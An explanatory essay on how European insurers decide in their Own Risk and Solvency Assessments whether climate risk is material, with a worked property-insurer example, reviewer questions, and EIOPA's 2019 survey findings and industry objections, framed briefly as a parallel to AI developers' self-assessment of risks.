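# Insurers that judge climate risk immaterial in their own risk assessments, and what this shows about self-assessment by AI developers

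## How an insurer assesses its own risks and decides which ones matter

Insurers in the European Union and the United Kingdom must regularly assess the risks that could damage them and work out how much capital those risks require. Each insurer does this work itself and decides early on which risks are large enough to deserve detailed analysis. Supervisors are concerned about this step because some insurers have set climate risk aside there, often with little explanation, and insurers with similar business have reached opposite conclusions. This raises the question of what happens when the firm that must assess a risk also decides whether it matters. The same question arises for the companies that build the most capable AI models, which have a large say in choosing the dangers they will assess.

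### The assessment and its owner

Article 45 of Solvency II, the EU's law on the capital, governance and reporting of insurers, requires every insurer to carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, or ORSA. The UK took over the law and has since adapted it. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's national insurance supervisors, publishes the article on its page *Own risk and solvency assessment*. In an ORSA, the insurer estimates its overall solvency needs, meaning the capital and other protection it needs given its particular risks, strategy and risk limits, and checks that it meets its legal capital requirements continuously. It also judges how far its real risks depart from the assumptions behind the Solvency Capital Requirement, or SCR, the amount of capital that the law obliges it to hold.

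The SCR is based on a one-year horizon. An insurer calculates it with a standard formula or its own model, aiming for enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred. The SCR includes only risks that the insurer can quantify. The ORSA must also include risks that are hard to measure, such as damage to the insurer's reputation, and risks that would take many years to appear. An insurer that cannot cover its SCR is breaking the law, but the ORSA sets no capital requirement, and supervisors can adjust the SCR only through other procedures in the directive. An insurer that reports a large climate loss in its ORSA therefore does not have to hold more capital for that reason alone, which weakens one motive for playing the risk down.

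EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) contains its guidelines on the ORSA. EIOPA leaves the method to the insurer because the assessment represents the insurer's own view of its risks. The insurer starts with a written policy, approved by the board, that covers how often it will carry out the assessment, what quality of data it needs and which tests it will run. These include reverse stress tests, in which the insurer starts from its own failure and works out what could cause it. People from across the company then help assess the risks and the capital needed to cover them. The board steers the assessment, challenges both the choice of risks and the results, and approves the outcome, which the insurer must take into account when it plans its capital, business and products. The insurer repeats the assessment at least once a year and after any significant change in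 its risks. It keeps a record of each assessment that is detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate and describes how the board challenged the work.

Article 306 of the detailed EU rules, on EIOPA's page *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report*, lists what an insurer must report to its supervisor. The report covers the results and the insurer's conclusions, the methods and main assumptions, and a comparison of the insurer's estimated needs with its legal requirements and its own funds (the capital it has available to absorb losses). It must also describe any quantifiable risks that the SCR leaves out. The insurer may send its internal report if that has enough detail. The supervisor can question any of this, but starts from an account of the risks that the insurer chose to study.

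### Where the materiality screen sits

An insurer has to consider every risk but does not have to study each one in depth. Article 262 of the detailed rules, on EIOPA's page *Overall solvency needs*, requires it to cover the risks it faces and those it could come to face as its strategy or the economy changes, over whatever periods matter for its long-term risks. For all *material* risks, EIOPA's guidelines also call for an estimate of capital needs and a description of other protection. Where appropriate, the insurer also puts the material risks through stress tests or scenario analysis, which means working out how a described future would affect the firm.

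After listing its risks, an insurer applies a materiality screen to decide which ones matter enough for further analysis. A conclusion that a risk does not is an immateriality finding. The screen can be simple. Some insurers keep a register in which they score each risk's probability and impact as low, medium or high and note how many years away it is. EIOPA's guidelines allow a similar shortcut when an insurer compares its risks with the assumptions behind the SCR. The insurer may start with a qualitative assessment, and if that suggests no significant difference, it need not calculate anything.

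There is no numerical threshold for materiality. During the consultation on the guidelines, industry respondents asked for a level of materiality comparable to that of the standard formula or the insurer's internal model. EIOPA declined to treat either as a general cut-off. This was sensible, since one purpose of the ORSA is to catch risks that the SCR leaves out, but it left each insurer to decide for itself which risks are material.

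EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) applied this scheme to climate change, after EIOPA found that only a small minority of ORSAs used climate scenarios. It lists what national supervisors should expect of insurers. The insurer first looks for material exposures, using both qualitative and quantitative evidence. Qualitatively, it can trace how climate change would affect ordinary insurance risks, such as claims, investment losses or the failure of a business partner. For quantitative evidence, it can examine the carbon footprint of its investments and the location of the property it insures. It should then test any material risk, where appropriate, against at least two long-term scenarios, one with global warming below 2°C and one with warming above 2°C.

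An insurer that finds climate risk immaterial must explain in its report to the supervisor how it reached that conclusion. It is then not expected to run the two scenarios. Because a short explanation can replace a substantial analysis, the quality of the explanation matters a great deal.

Only a stated conclusion that climate risk is not material counts as an immateriality finding. An ORSA may lack climate scenarios because the insurer never considered the question, or because it accepts that the risk is serious but says it lacks the data to model it. Some insurers gave the national supervisors that work with EIOPA this second reason.

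### Who the users are

In paragraph 3.9 of the Opinion, EIOPA explains that under Solvency II a risk is material where ignoring it "could influence the decision-making or the judgement of the users of the information". For an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), EIOPA says those users are the insurer's board and relevant staff. The insurer therefore decides for itself whether a risk is material, based on whether the risk could matter to its own decisions.

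Article 305 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) contains another test, for information that insurers report to supervisors. Such information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could influence the supervisors' decisions or judgement, so somebody outside the firm sets the standard. But the test applies to what the insurer submits, after it has chosen which risks to analyse. For example, an insurer that never modelled floods would have no flood estimate to leave out.

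The audience for the assessment matters partly because whether a risk is material depends on the decisions the board is making. Two boards can therefore apply the same definition correctly and reach different conclusions. A board that plans three years ahead and can reprice its policies every year may sincerely believe that the climate of 2050 has no bearing on its current choices. A board with the same customers that is deciding whether to commit to a coastal region for a generation would see it very differently.

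The board has to judge whether an analysis could change its mind before anyone has done the analysis. If it wrongly treats a small risk as material, further work will show that the risk is small, and the firm will have lost some staff time. A serious risk that it wrongly judges immaterial gets no further work, so the error can persist from one year's ORSA to the next. The firm also has an incentive to find risks immaterial, because doing so saves work immediately, while any harm from a mistake comes later.

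There are decent arguments for the insider's test of materiality. The ORSA exists to improve the insurer's own decisions, and EIOPA stressed in 2015 that insurers should not treat it as a compliance exercise. If the test were what might interest a supervisor, insurers would have reason to write for the supervisor, and boards might take less notice of the result. A board also cannot dismiss a risk merely by being determined to carry on regardless, because the test is whether ignoring the risk *could* influence a decision. The users whose decisions count include staff, presumably among them the people who price flood cover, and the risk might affect their decisions even if the board's stayed the same. But the test does not provide an outside check, which has to come from a supervisor who reads the insurer's explanation and is willing to dispute it.

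### Physical risk, transition risk and the planning horizon

Climate change can hurt an insurer in two separate ways, and a careful screen has to look for both. The first is physical risk, which is loss from the effects of climate change, whether sudden, such as storms and floods, or slow, such as rising seas. In an example in the Opinion, an insurer modelled a windstorm followed by floods, using a study that mapped flood-prone sites in Portugal. The insurer assumed that households would lose all their contents, that property would lose 10% of its value and that motor vehicles would lose 5%.

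Transition risk is the risk of loss from the shift to a low-carbon economy. An insurer can face it through the shares and bonds it holds to pay future claims, so even a company that insures no buildings can have a material exposure. If a government introduces a carbon tax, for example, investors may immediately mark down companies that emit a lot of carbon, which reduces the value of the insurer's holdings and therefore its own funds. One insurer in EIOPA's collection estimated how warming of 1.5°C, 2°C and 3°C would each affect its investments between 2018 and 2033.

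EIOPA identifies two mistakes in assessing physical risk. One is to consider only which places are at risk today, because a place that is safe now may flood later as the sea rises. The other is to conclude too early that the risk is immaterial because reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, currently covers the losses. An insurer can rely on reinsurance only while another company will sell it at a price the insurer can pay, and EIOPA warns that rising physical risk may make it harder to obtain.

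The hardest part of screening risks is choosing the time horizon. An insurer has to project its capital needs over at least the period its business plan covers, and insurers commonly use three to five years for the ORSA. EIOPA's climate horizons are much longer. Its short term is the next 5 to 10 years, its mid-term the next 30, and its long term the next 80, to the end of the century. A risk that builds slowly can therefore look negligible over the planning period even if it becomes large later, and some insurers cited the mismatch in horizons as a reason for not doing further quantitative work on climate scenarios.

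The length of its plan does not excuse an insurer from looking further ahead. Article 262 makes the relevant period depend on the risk, and EIOPA's guidelines call for a medium-term or long-term view "as appropriate", which leaves part of the judgement to the firm. Climate risk also exists in the near term. EIOPA points to strong evidence that climate change already affects extreme weather, and investors could reprice carbon-intensive assets within any three-year plan.

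EIOPA concedes that nobody can forecast how population, government policy and technology will change over 80 years, and that the models would be uncertain even if those changes were known. So it does not ask insurers to extend their ordinary projections to the end of the century. It accepts rougher figures for the long scenarios, and less frequent updates where no new material exposure has appeared. Insurers with no experience of such scenarios may begin with a largely qualitative analysis. The scenarios are meant to test whether an insurer's business strategy would work under different futures, and a precise balance sheet for 2100 would add very little to that test.

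### What the screen is for

Without a materiality screen, every insurer would have to analyse every risk in depth. For example, a small company that sells dental cover and keeps its money in short-dated government bonds would have to spend staff time on two long-term climate scenarios that would probably tell its board nothing useful. The same would be true of dozens of other remote risks, and a board that received detailed studies of all of them would find it harder to notice the few that could bankrupt the company.

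Insurers argued along these lines when EIOPA consulted on the Opinion. In *Insurers warn EIOPA against prescriptiveness in ORSA climate risk requirements*, Insurance Europe, the industry's European federation, held that an insurer should run climate scenarios only if it faces material climate risks, and that each insurer should decide whether to run them based on its own situation and geography. The first point is easy to accept, but the second is a problem because an insurer that can choose not to run the scenarios can also choose not to produce the evidence that would show whether the risk is material.

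EIOPA has tried to improve how insurers judge materiality while leaving the decision to them. Its optional *Application guidance on climate change materiality assessments and climate change scenarios* (2022) provides worked case studies, partly to lower costs for small and mid-sized insurers and partly to make insurers' reports easier to compare. In April 2026, EIOPA (2026) proposed shortening 13 sets of its general guidelines, including those on the ORSA, to reduce the burden on firms. *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises the response of the Actuarial Association of Europe, which estimated that around 83 of 294 guidelines would be deleted. EIOPA justified some of the deletions on the ground that insurers already follow the practice, but the association replied that insurers may follow it consistently because the guideline exists.

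The European Parliament and Council of the European Union have since written the climate materiality assessment into the directive itself. Their *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) adds Article 45a, and the revised regime takes effect on 30 January 2027. Every insurer will have to assess whether it has material exposure to climate change and demonstrate the materiality of that exposure in its ORSA. Those with material exposure must specify the two long-term scenarios and analyse their effect on the business at least every three years. Insurers classified as small and non-complex are exempt from the scenario requirement even if their exposure is material, but they must still assess materiality.

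Under the amended directive, an insurer will also have to indicate whether it has any material exposure to climate risk and, where relevant, whether it has taken any action. This will appear in the part of its annual public report meant for market professionals, so investors and competitors will be able to see which companies have reported no material exposure. That provision does not require insurers to give their reasoning.

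## A worked example of one insurer and opposite conclusions

An invented property insurer, with made-up figures, shows how boards can reach opposite conclusions in good faith. It insures homes and small businesses against storms and floods. It has own funds of €500m, and its board treats a risk as material if it could cost more than 5% of that, or €25m, in a year. Customers' weather claims come to €60m a year (gross). Reinsurers pay two-thirds, so the insurer bears €20m (net). Climate change raises weather claims by 2% a year. The company also holds €120m of bonds from businesses in carbon-intensive sectors, such as oil and steel.

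A rise of 2% a year is realistic for flood claims, though towards the high end. EIOPA's *Report on non-life underwriting and pricing in light of climate change* (2021) cites a study by Tesselaar and colleagues that projects average flood premiums in the EU about 3.5 times as high by 2080 under a scenario of moderate emissions, or roughly 2.1% a year. *Climate change is pushing us towards an uninsurable world*, an opinion column in the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast by the reinsurer Swiss Re that property premiums in the United States will rise by 2.4% a year. The British insurers' trade association made a lower estimate in 2009, that 4°C of warming would add about 21% to the flood part of premiums. A rise of 2% a year adds 81% over thirty years.

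To keep the arithmetic simple, the company neither grows nor shrinks, and all sums are in today's money.

### Five choices that decide the answer

**Horizon.** After *n* years, the extra net claims in a year are €20m × (1.02ⁿ − 1). A board that looks three years ahead gets:

€20m × (1.0612 − 1) = €1.2m

This is about a twentieth of the threshold, and the board could reasonably move on to other business. A board that looks thirty years ahead gets:

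€20m × (1.8114 − 1) = €16.2m

That is still below €25m, so a longer horizon does not by itself change the conclusion at this threshold. The net figure would not exceed €25m until year 41. But a board that would not ask about a €1.2m loss would probably want to know more about one that is two-thirds of its threshold and rising.

EIOPA's *Consultation paper on Application guidance on running climate change materiality assessment* (2021) suggests time horizons of one to five years for business plans and risk limits, five to ten years for judging whether a new product will stay viable, and ten years or more for the long term. If the company were considering a new kind of flood cover, ten years would therefore be a more sensible horizon than three, and by then the extra net claims would be €4.4m a year.

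**Gross or net.** The same thirty-year rise looks very different before reinsurance:

€60m × (1.8114 − 1) = €48.7m

This is almost twice the threshold, and the gross figure crosses €25m in year 18. A board would therefore find the risk material over thirty years if it counted gross losses, but not if it counted net losses.

The case for the net figure is that it shows what the company itself pays out in claims. EIOPA warns about relying on reinsurance but notes in the consultation paper that reinsurance can have a significant impact. Most of the paper's calculations leave it out for simplicity.

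Over thirty years the gross figure is probably the better guide, because the net figure leaves out what the company pays for reinsurance. In the example, the reinsurers' share of claims rises from €40m a year to €72.5m. Reinsurers typically renegotiate property contracts every year (Möhr, Yong and Zweimueller, 2025, *Mind the climate-related protection gap*, Bank for International Settlements), so they are unlikely to absorb an extra €32.5m a year indefinitely. If they pass all of it on, the company's yearly costs rise by €16.2m in claims and €32.5m in reinsurance premiums, which adds up to the gross increase of €48.7m.

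The share that reinsurers pay can also fall. Möhr and colleagues report that the largest global reinsurers bore only about 10% of the world's losses from natural catastrophes in 2023, mainly because many losses from hailstorms and thunderstorms were too small for reinsurance contracts to cover. An insurer that suffers several such storms in a year may have to pay for most of the damage itself.

**Average or extreme.** The calculations so far use average claims, which barely reflect the risk of a rare, severe flood. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 200 chance of a flood that would cost the company's customers €200m. Averaged over many years, that flood adds €1m a year to gross claims, or €2m if climate change makes it twice as likely. No board would call that €1m increase material, but the yearly chance of a loss equal to 40% of own funds has doubled. Reinsurance would normally cover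 much of that loss, up to the limit in the contract.

Losses from severe floods may also grow faster than losses from ordinary ones. The British study that estimated a rise of about 21% in flood premiums found that the insured loss from a 1-in-100-year inland flood would rise by 30%.

The company could reply that its Solvency Capital Requirement already allows for such a flood, but that is true only for the next year. If today's 1-in-200 flood becomes a 1-in-100 flood, the company will need more capital, and its board should learn that from the ORSA. Some insurers have tested extremes properly. In one example EIOPA collected, an insurer ran a reverse stress test with four European windstorms in a single year, the last of which came after its reinsurance had run out.

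**Splitting.** Suppose that investors turn against carbon-intensive companies and the insurer's bonds fall by 15%. The loss is:

€120m × 0.15 = €18m

On its own, this is below €25m. So are the extra net claims of €16.2m after thirty years. If one team assesses the insurance business and another the investments, each can correctly report that its own risk is immaterial. If both losses fall in the same year, the cost is:

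€16.2m + €18m = €34.2m

This is well above the threshold, even though neither team has made a mistake.

If the bonds fell in year 3, the total would be only €19.2m. It passes €25m from year 16 onwards, provided that the company still holds such bonds by then. There are reasons to think that storms and bond prices are connected, though a sceptic could put a bad year for both down to bad luck. One insurer in EIOPA's collection imagined severe storms and floods that helped a government win an election on promises of climate action, after which it quickly banned diesel engines in major cities. In that scenario the physical damage causes the transition risk. Both sides of the balance sheet can also come under pressure together if fewer people have insurance. *The insurance–bank nexus* (2026), from CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, warns that a growing share of uninsured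 losses could lead to forced sales of assets and strain insurers' balance sheets.

Solvency II sets no figure for materiality, so the company could also have chosen a threshold of 1% of own funds (€5m). The thirty-year net rise of €16.2m would then be more than three times the threshold, and the net figure would cross it in year 12. The fall in the value of the bonds would also be material by itself.

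The company could also measure the risk against its profit instead of its own funds. If it earns €30m a year, extra claims of €16.2m would wipe out more than half of that profit. A board using this measure would find it hard to call the risk immaterial.

The table shows each result against both thresholds.

| Loss | Cost in the year | Share of own funds | At 5% (€25m) | At 1% (€5m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
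| Extra claims after 3 years, net | €1.2m | 0.2% | Immaterial | Immaterial |
| Extra claims after 3 years, gross | €3.7m | 0.7% | Immaterial | Immaterial |
| Extra claims after 30 years, net | €16.2m | 3.2% | Immaterial | Material |
| Extra claims after 30 years, gross | €48.7m | 9.7% | Material | Material |
| 15% fall in the bonds | €18.0m | 3.6% | Immaterial | Material |
| Net claims after 30 years and the bond fall together | €34.2m | 6.8% | Material | Material |

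The climate, customers and bonds are the same in every row. A board that wanted to avoid further work could pick a short horizon, count net claims, use averages, assess each risk separately and set a high threshold. It could defend each choice, and its report might not mention them.

### Can the insurer simply raise its prices?

The company's stronger defence is that most property policies last one year. If claims rise by 2%, it can charge more at the next renewal, so it can account for the climate of 2055 in its 2055 premiums. AMICE (2021), the European association of mutual and cooperative insurers, made this argument when EIOPA consulted on its climate Opinion. It said that climate change was gradual and that insurers could adapt their premiums, reinsurance and investments as it progressed.

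Insurers work this way in practice. Most of those surveyed for *Too hot to insure* (Khoo and Yong, 2023), another BIS paper, did not include climate change explicitly in their prices. They expected any effect to show up in claims and then in the next round of premiums. The Actuarial Association of Europe told EIOPA that an individual insurer can validly argue that its prices need to cover only the next year.

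The invented company shows how strong a defence annual repricing can be. If it never raised its premiums, its extra net claims over thirty years would add up to about €228m, almost half of its own funds. If it instead reset its premiums every year to match the previous year's claims, its annual shortfall would be only one year's growth in claims. That is €0.4m in the first year and €0.7m in the thirtieth, or €2.1m if it counts gross claims. These shortfalls are immaterial at either threshold, and gradual growth in claims would barely hurt the company over any horizon.

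This works if customers accept the higher premiums and reinsurance stays available at a price that the company can pass on. EIOPA asked insurance associations to examine a 2013 flood in Germany, a 2014 flood in Sweden and a 2017 forest fire in Portugal. In all three cases, insurers neither raised prices nor stopped offering cover in the affected region. This is some evidence that insurers can keep offering cover after a bad event, although the associations chose the events themselves. It is weaker support for the repricing argument, since the insurers did not reprice.

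Elsewhere, premiums have jumped after a disaster. Before the German floods of 2002, insurers had based their premiums on a maximum flood loss of €2.5bn, but the economic losses came to €11.6bn. Insurers then reduced cover in high-risk areas and raised premiums in the riskiest parts of Saxony by up to 60%. Premiums had not kept up with the risk because a rare flood hardly appears in claims data until it happens. The share of people in Germany with insurance still rose later, partly because of better flood prevention and data.

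Customers have had a harder time. In 2017, California's insurance department saw homeowners who had been paying $800 to $1,000 a year face renewals of $2,500 to $5,000. In 2018, after a disastrous wildfire season, insurers dropped fire cover for over 88,000 of the state's residents. In Australia, an insurer temporarily withdrew from two towns that had flooded three times in two years.

Even steady price increases can eventually make insurance unaffordable. Tesselaar and colleagues estimated that 23% of households in high-risk areas of the EU could not afford flood insurance in 2020, and projected that this share would reach 36% by 2080 with moderate emissions and 41% with very high emissions. Where insurance is voluntary, they expected most people at risk of flooding to end up without cover. In its response to EIOPA on pricing, AMICE (2021) accepted that without adaptation and prevention,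 some risks could become uninsurable, because customers could not afford the cover or insurers could not price the most extreme risks at all.

Governments can also restrict prices. French law fixes the extra premium for natural catastrophes as a percentage of the underlying policy's premium, and insurers in California need approval for their rates. Reinsurers face no such limits in most markets and tend to charge more after a severe year, just when insurers most want protection. An insurer may then have to choose between absorbing the higher cost and leaving the area.

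Leaving protects the company from claims, but it also ends the income from those customers. Annual repricing therefore makes the insurer less likely to lose money on policies it has already sold, but more likely to lose the business. The customers who leave first may well be those with the safest houses, who get the least for their money, so the remaining customers would be riskier and premiums would have to rise again. A materiality screen based only on claims would miss this, and claims might even fall as the company shrank.

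The defence therefore works much better as an argument about solvency than about materiality. An insurer that leaves a flood-prone town early enough may remain solvent. But if much of its business is in such towns, its board would surely want to know years in advance that it might have to leave, which makes the risk material in EIOPA's sense. The defence is also hard to check from outside. Khoo and Yong say supervisors struggle to tell whether policies are too cheap, because most of the surveyed insurers do not price climate risk explicitly.

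### A life insurer and a firm with little to fear

A life insurer cannot use the repricing defence in the same way. It may have promised a customer a fixed pension for thirty years, and it cannot raise the price later. It usually buys long-dated bonds to match such promises, which makes its investments more sensitive to changes in investors' views.

How far a bond's price falls depends on its duration, which is roughly the average number of years until it pays out. If investors demand an extra percentage point of yield from carbon-intensive companies, those companies' bonds lose about 1% of their price for each year of duration. With a duration of three years, the property insurer's €120m holding would lose about 3%, or €3.6m. With a duration of fifteen years, it would lose about 15%, or €18m. A 15% fall is therefore a severe shock for a property insurer with short-dated bonds, but a fairly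 moderate one for a life insurer. Life insurers also tend to hold far more investments for each euro of own funds. A life insurer with the same €500m of own funds and €600m of these bonds would lose €90m in a 15% fall, which is material at either threshold.

The life insurer might answer that it plans to hold the bonds until they are repaid, so a temporary fall in price does not matter. That is reasonable if the companies that issued them survive, but some may not last fifteen years, and the fall in market value reduces own funds in the meantime. The life and health insurers in Khoo and Yong's survey saw no immediate, significant effect of climate change on the risks they insure. They may be right about deaths and illness, but climate change could still significantly affect their investments.

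Some insurers are right to judge climate risk immaterial. A hypothetical insurer that pays customers' legal bills has own funds of €50m, invests only in government bonds that mature within two years, and pays out €20m in claims a year. About €0.1m of that comes from disputes over storm damage, such as arguments with builders over repairs. If those claims grew by 2% a year for thirty years and then tripled in one stormy year, they would cost about €0.4m more than today, which is less than 1% of own funds (€0.5m). The insurer has no reinsurance to lose and no carbon-intensive bonds that could add to the loss. Its finding holds under every choice that changed the answer for the property insurer, and it could explain this to its supervisor briefly.

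### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer doesn't need to build a climate model to test an insurer's finding that climate risk is immaterial. The reviewer's questions also apply to most other risks that a firm assesses for itself, including the dangers that an AI developer decides not to study.

- How far ahead did the firm look, and does that match the decisions that its board is making? A three-year horizon is a poor basis for a twenty-year commitment.
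- Are the losses before or after reinsurance? If after, what happens when the reinsurance costs more or covers less?
- Does the figure describe an average year or a very bad one?
- Which losses did the firm assess separately, and what would they add up to in the same year?
- What was the threshold, and did the firm choose it before it saw the results?
- If the firm expects to raise its prices, by how much would they have to go up, and would customers pay? The firm should also say what it would lose if it had to leave an area.
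- What is the smallest change in the assumptions that would make the risk material? The property insurer's thirty-year finding fails as soon as it counts gross claims or lowers its threshold to 3%. If a firm cannot say what would reverse its conclusion, it has probably not tested it.

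## The EU insurance authority's two reviews, 2020 and 2024

EIOPA has reviewed twice how European insurers deal with climate change in their ORSAs. The first review covered assessments from 2019, and the second took place in 2024. In between, EIOPA told national supervisors what to expect of insurers when they screen risks for materiality, and the insurers' associations argued that this was asking too much. The reviews give only a rough before-and-after comparison because EIOPA looked at a different mix of firms each time.

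### What insurers wrote in 2019

National authorities supervise the EU's insurers, so EIOPA had to get its evidence from those authorities. It sent an information request to supervisors in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The *Consultation Paper on draft Opinion* (2020), in which EIOPA first set out its climate expectations for comment, summarises the replies in Annex 1.

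All thirty supervisors replied. Their replies covered the ORSAs of 1,682 insurers and reinsurers, about three-quarters of the firms under Solvency II. These firms had more than 80% of both the non-life market, by premiums, and the life market, by assets.

EIOPA reported that at most 13% of the ORSAs, from about 219 firms, referred to climate scenarios. In many countries, supervisors had also counted ORSAs that assessed climate risk in some other way or merely mentioned it, so the share of insurers that had worked through a scenario was probably lower. EIOPA did not estimate how much lower.

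Because insurers might have done the work and reported it elsewhere, EIOPA also asked about other documents, such as annual and sustainability reports. Twenty-three supervisors looked at those of 820 insurers and found references to climate scenarios in at most 10% of them. One supervisor found a detailed account of how one of Europe's largest insurance groups was using scenarios that ran as far as 2040, with warming from well below 2°C to 4°C, and had mapped which economic sectors would be most affected. So the methods existed, at least for a firm with the staff to use them.

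Of the ORSAs that described any climate analysis, 58% had only qualitative analysis, 20% only quantitative and 22% both. If these are the same reports that make up the 13%, about 5% of the insurers in the sample, or some 90 firms, had quantified their climate risk.

Most of the insurers' analyses covered only one to five years or gave no period, and EIOPA found them hard to tell apart from the catastrophe scenarios that insurers already run. One insurer, for example, assumed that more windstorms would raise its loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) by 30% in the first year and 10% in the second. Few insurers started from a path for emissions or temperature. One that did used a very high-emissions pathway from the UN's climate science panel and raised its estimated losses by 38% for floods and 82% for the sea.

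Insurers wrote even less about transition risk. In the qualitative analyses they noted, in general terms, that investments in carbon-intensive sectors would be most exposed, but supervisors recorded no explicit assessment of the size of that exposure. Yet the same insurers described at some length what they were doing about the risk, such as refusing to invest in coal. Refusing may be sensible, but an insurer that has not measured its exposure cannot know how much of the risk that removes.

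The consultation paper did not give the year of the ORSAs, and AMICE complained about this in its *Consultation on draft supervisory opinion* (2021). EIOPA identified them in the final Opinion as the 2019 assessments. The date counts in the insurers' favour, because EIOPA had recommended only in September 2019 that they consider climate risks beyond the one-year horizon of the Solvency Capital Requirement, and it had not yet asked for particular scenarios. The 13% therefore measures what insurers did under their general duty to assess all their risks, before an EU-level supervisor had spelled out what that meant for climate change.

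### How many insurers called climate risk immaterial

EIOPA reports that insurers "sometimes" explained that climate risks were not material, citing their business model and the reinsurance they had in place. It gives no count of these insurers, including in Annex 1, and does not assess how good their explanations were. The other 87% of insurers produced ORSAs with no reference to climate scenarios, which does not mean that they all judged climate risk immaterial.

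Annex 1 records no insurer arguing that climate risk was immaterial over its planning horizon. The usual ORSA horizon of three to five years appears in a separate list of reasons for not taking quantitative scenarios further. The other reasons on that list were uncertainty and missing data about future physical risks, and the difficulty of quantifying an effect that depends on so many factors. None of these is a finding that climate risk is immaterial, and several insurers said they were already working on quantitative scenarios or meant to.

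An immateriality finding and a lack of data may have the same effect on the board, which gets no analysis either way. But a supervisor can respond to them differently. It can dispute an immateriality finding by asking for the reasoning and testing it. If an insurer says it lacks data, the supervisor can help it find some or tell it to make a rougher estimate.

Many insurers seem to have done neither. They acknowledged climate change as a risk, often in a part of the ORSA on "emerging risks", but described it only in general terms and did not assess how it would affect them. This may be the worst case for a supervisor, because the insurer has reached no conclusion to challenge.

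EIOPA cites a survey that makes it doubtful that the silent insurers had privately judged the risk to be small. The Sustainable Insurance Forum, a network of insurance supervisors, found that 72% of insurers expected climate change to affect their business, but only 15–20% had planned or started to follow an international task force's recommendations for disclosing climate risks. The survey concerned disclosure and a different group of firms, so its figures are not exactly comparable with those for the ORSA. But it is hard to believe that most insurers expected an effect on their business and had also concluded, after proper thought, that none of it mattered.

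### What EIOPA asked for at the screen

EIOPA responded with the final version of its Opinion in April 2021, maintaining that it was only confirming and clarifying what Solvency II already required.

EIOPA did not change the wording of the paragraphs on materiality after the consultation. To help with the qualitative part of the evidence, it supplies two grids, one for non-life insurers and one for life and health insurers. Each has seven rows for the ways climate change can cause losses, such as new policy, lawsuits, changes in technology and extreme weather. The four columns cover claims, investments, business partners, and an insurer's operations, reputation and strategy. An insurer can check whether each of the 28 cells applies to it.

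The grids make it harder for an insurer to judge climate risk immaterial without looking closely. A marine insurer that owns no property near the sea may still lose business if the world ships less oil and gas. An insurer that covers company directors may have to pay when investors sue them over climate change. A travel insurer may lose much of its market after a pandemic that climate change made more likely. In the life grid, EIOPA gives no example of transition risk leading to higher claims. Its examples of transition risk all concern investments, business partners or the insurer's own operations and strategy, so a life insurer that looks only at deaths and illness could miss this risk altogether.

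In paragraph 3.13, EIOPA warns about relying on current reinsurance, which was one of the two reasons insurers gave in 2019. It does not tell insurers to measure their losses before reinsurance, so an insurer may still count its cover if it has considered whether that cover will last. EIOPA does not define how much consideration is enough.

When an insurer concludes that climate change is not a material risk, EIOPA told supervisors in paragraph 3.14 to expect only "an explanation as to how that conclusion has been reached". It set no threshold, minimum period or standard of evidence for the explanation itself. Other paragraphs fill some of the gaps. The expectation of mixed evidence applies to every insurer, including one that finds nothing material, and under paragraph 3.28 the explanation goes in the report that the insurer sends to its supervisor. A strict supervisor could therefore send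 back a two-line explanation that mentioned the insurer's business model and contained no figures, while a lenient one could accept it. Thirty national authorities had to apply this text, so differences between countries were likely.

The draft had already limited the two long-term scenarios to material risks, which implied that an insurer without any was exempt. EIOPA made the exemption explicit in a new paragraph of the final version, 3.20, which states that the expectation does not apply to insurers that "concluded, and explained" that climate risk is not material. An insurer that does not mention climate change in its assessment, as most did not in 2019, therefore cannot claim the exemption.

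EIOPA made two smaller changes in its analysis of costs and benefits. In the draft, it described Solvency II as requiring insurers to identify and assess all risks, and in the final version, all *material* risks. The final wording fairly describes where detailed analysis is due, but an insurer has to examine a risk to some extent before it can know whether the risk is material. EIOPA also went from being "convinced" that the benefits outweighed the costs to being confident, by April, that they most likely would, and it conceded that it had not directly estimated the costs.

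### The industry's objections

AMICE and Insurance Europe both objected to the draft, mainly because the ORSA is the insurer's own assessment. AMICE wanted the insurer to decide whether to analyse climate change at all, over what period and in how much detail. It objected less to common scenarios in exercises that examine the whole financial system, but thought that a standard scenario inside the ORSA would replace the insurer's understanding of its risks with somebody else's. Insurance Europe added that the ORSA was not necessarily the best tool for standardised scenarios.

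EIOPA left insurers much freedom over method. They can write their own scenarios or adapt public ones, and they can choose a different pair of temperatures if that suits their exposures better. The associations still had some reason to worry, because EIOPA also wrote that it wanted to move towards "a degree of standardisation".

The associations' argument is persuasive about how to assess climate risk, since an insurer knows its own customers better than EIOPA does, but much weaker about whether to assess the risk at all. Other tools would not replace the ORSA either. In a sector-wide stress test, for example, the supervisor applies the same shock to many firms, which helps to compare them but may miss a weakness that only one has.

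In the second objection, AMICE argued that insurers which "do not identify significant climate risks" should not have to run climate scenarios. It also thought that a fixed requirement could narrow insurers' attention so much that they missed other important developments. EIOPA met most of this objection with the exemption in paragraph 3.20. But AMICE's wording covers both insurers whose risk is small and insurers that never looked for it. The requirement that insurers explain their conclusion separates the two cases only if supervisors read the explanations.

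AMICE's position on the screen was closer to EIOPA's than its tone suggests. It proposed that supervisors encourage and challenge large insurers to make a first assessment, identifying their climate risks and judging the effects over one to three years and over more than five. This resembles EIOPA's screen, but without the numbers and only for large insurers.

AMICE also objected, fairly, that EIOPA's examples were mostly losses, although climate change and the responses to it can also reduce claims. Solar panels damaged by hail are easier to replace than a roof, and greenhouses with tempered glass withstand hail better. Milder winters may prevent some deaths while heatwaves cause others. Deaths in a heatwave increase what life insurers pay out on death cover but reduce what they pay in pensions, and many insurers sell both. An insurer can reasonably include such effects in its materiality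 screen, but it should check that the gains would arrive in the same years as the losses and among the same customers, because savings from a mild winter in 2040 would not be available to cover claims from a heatwave in 2035.

The third objection was that long-term scenarios do not help insurers make decisions. AMICE said that quantitative scenarios longer than five to ten years were "not very useful", since insurers generally plan no more than ten years ahead and any numbers beyond that would be speculation. It pointed to an exploratory exercise in France, where it thought scenarios over several decades had produced no real insight.

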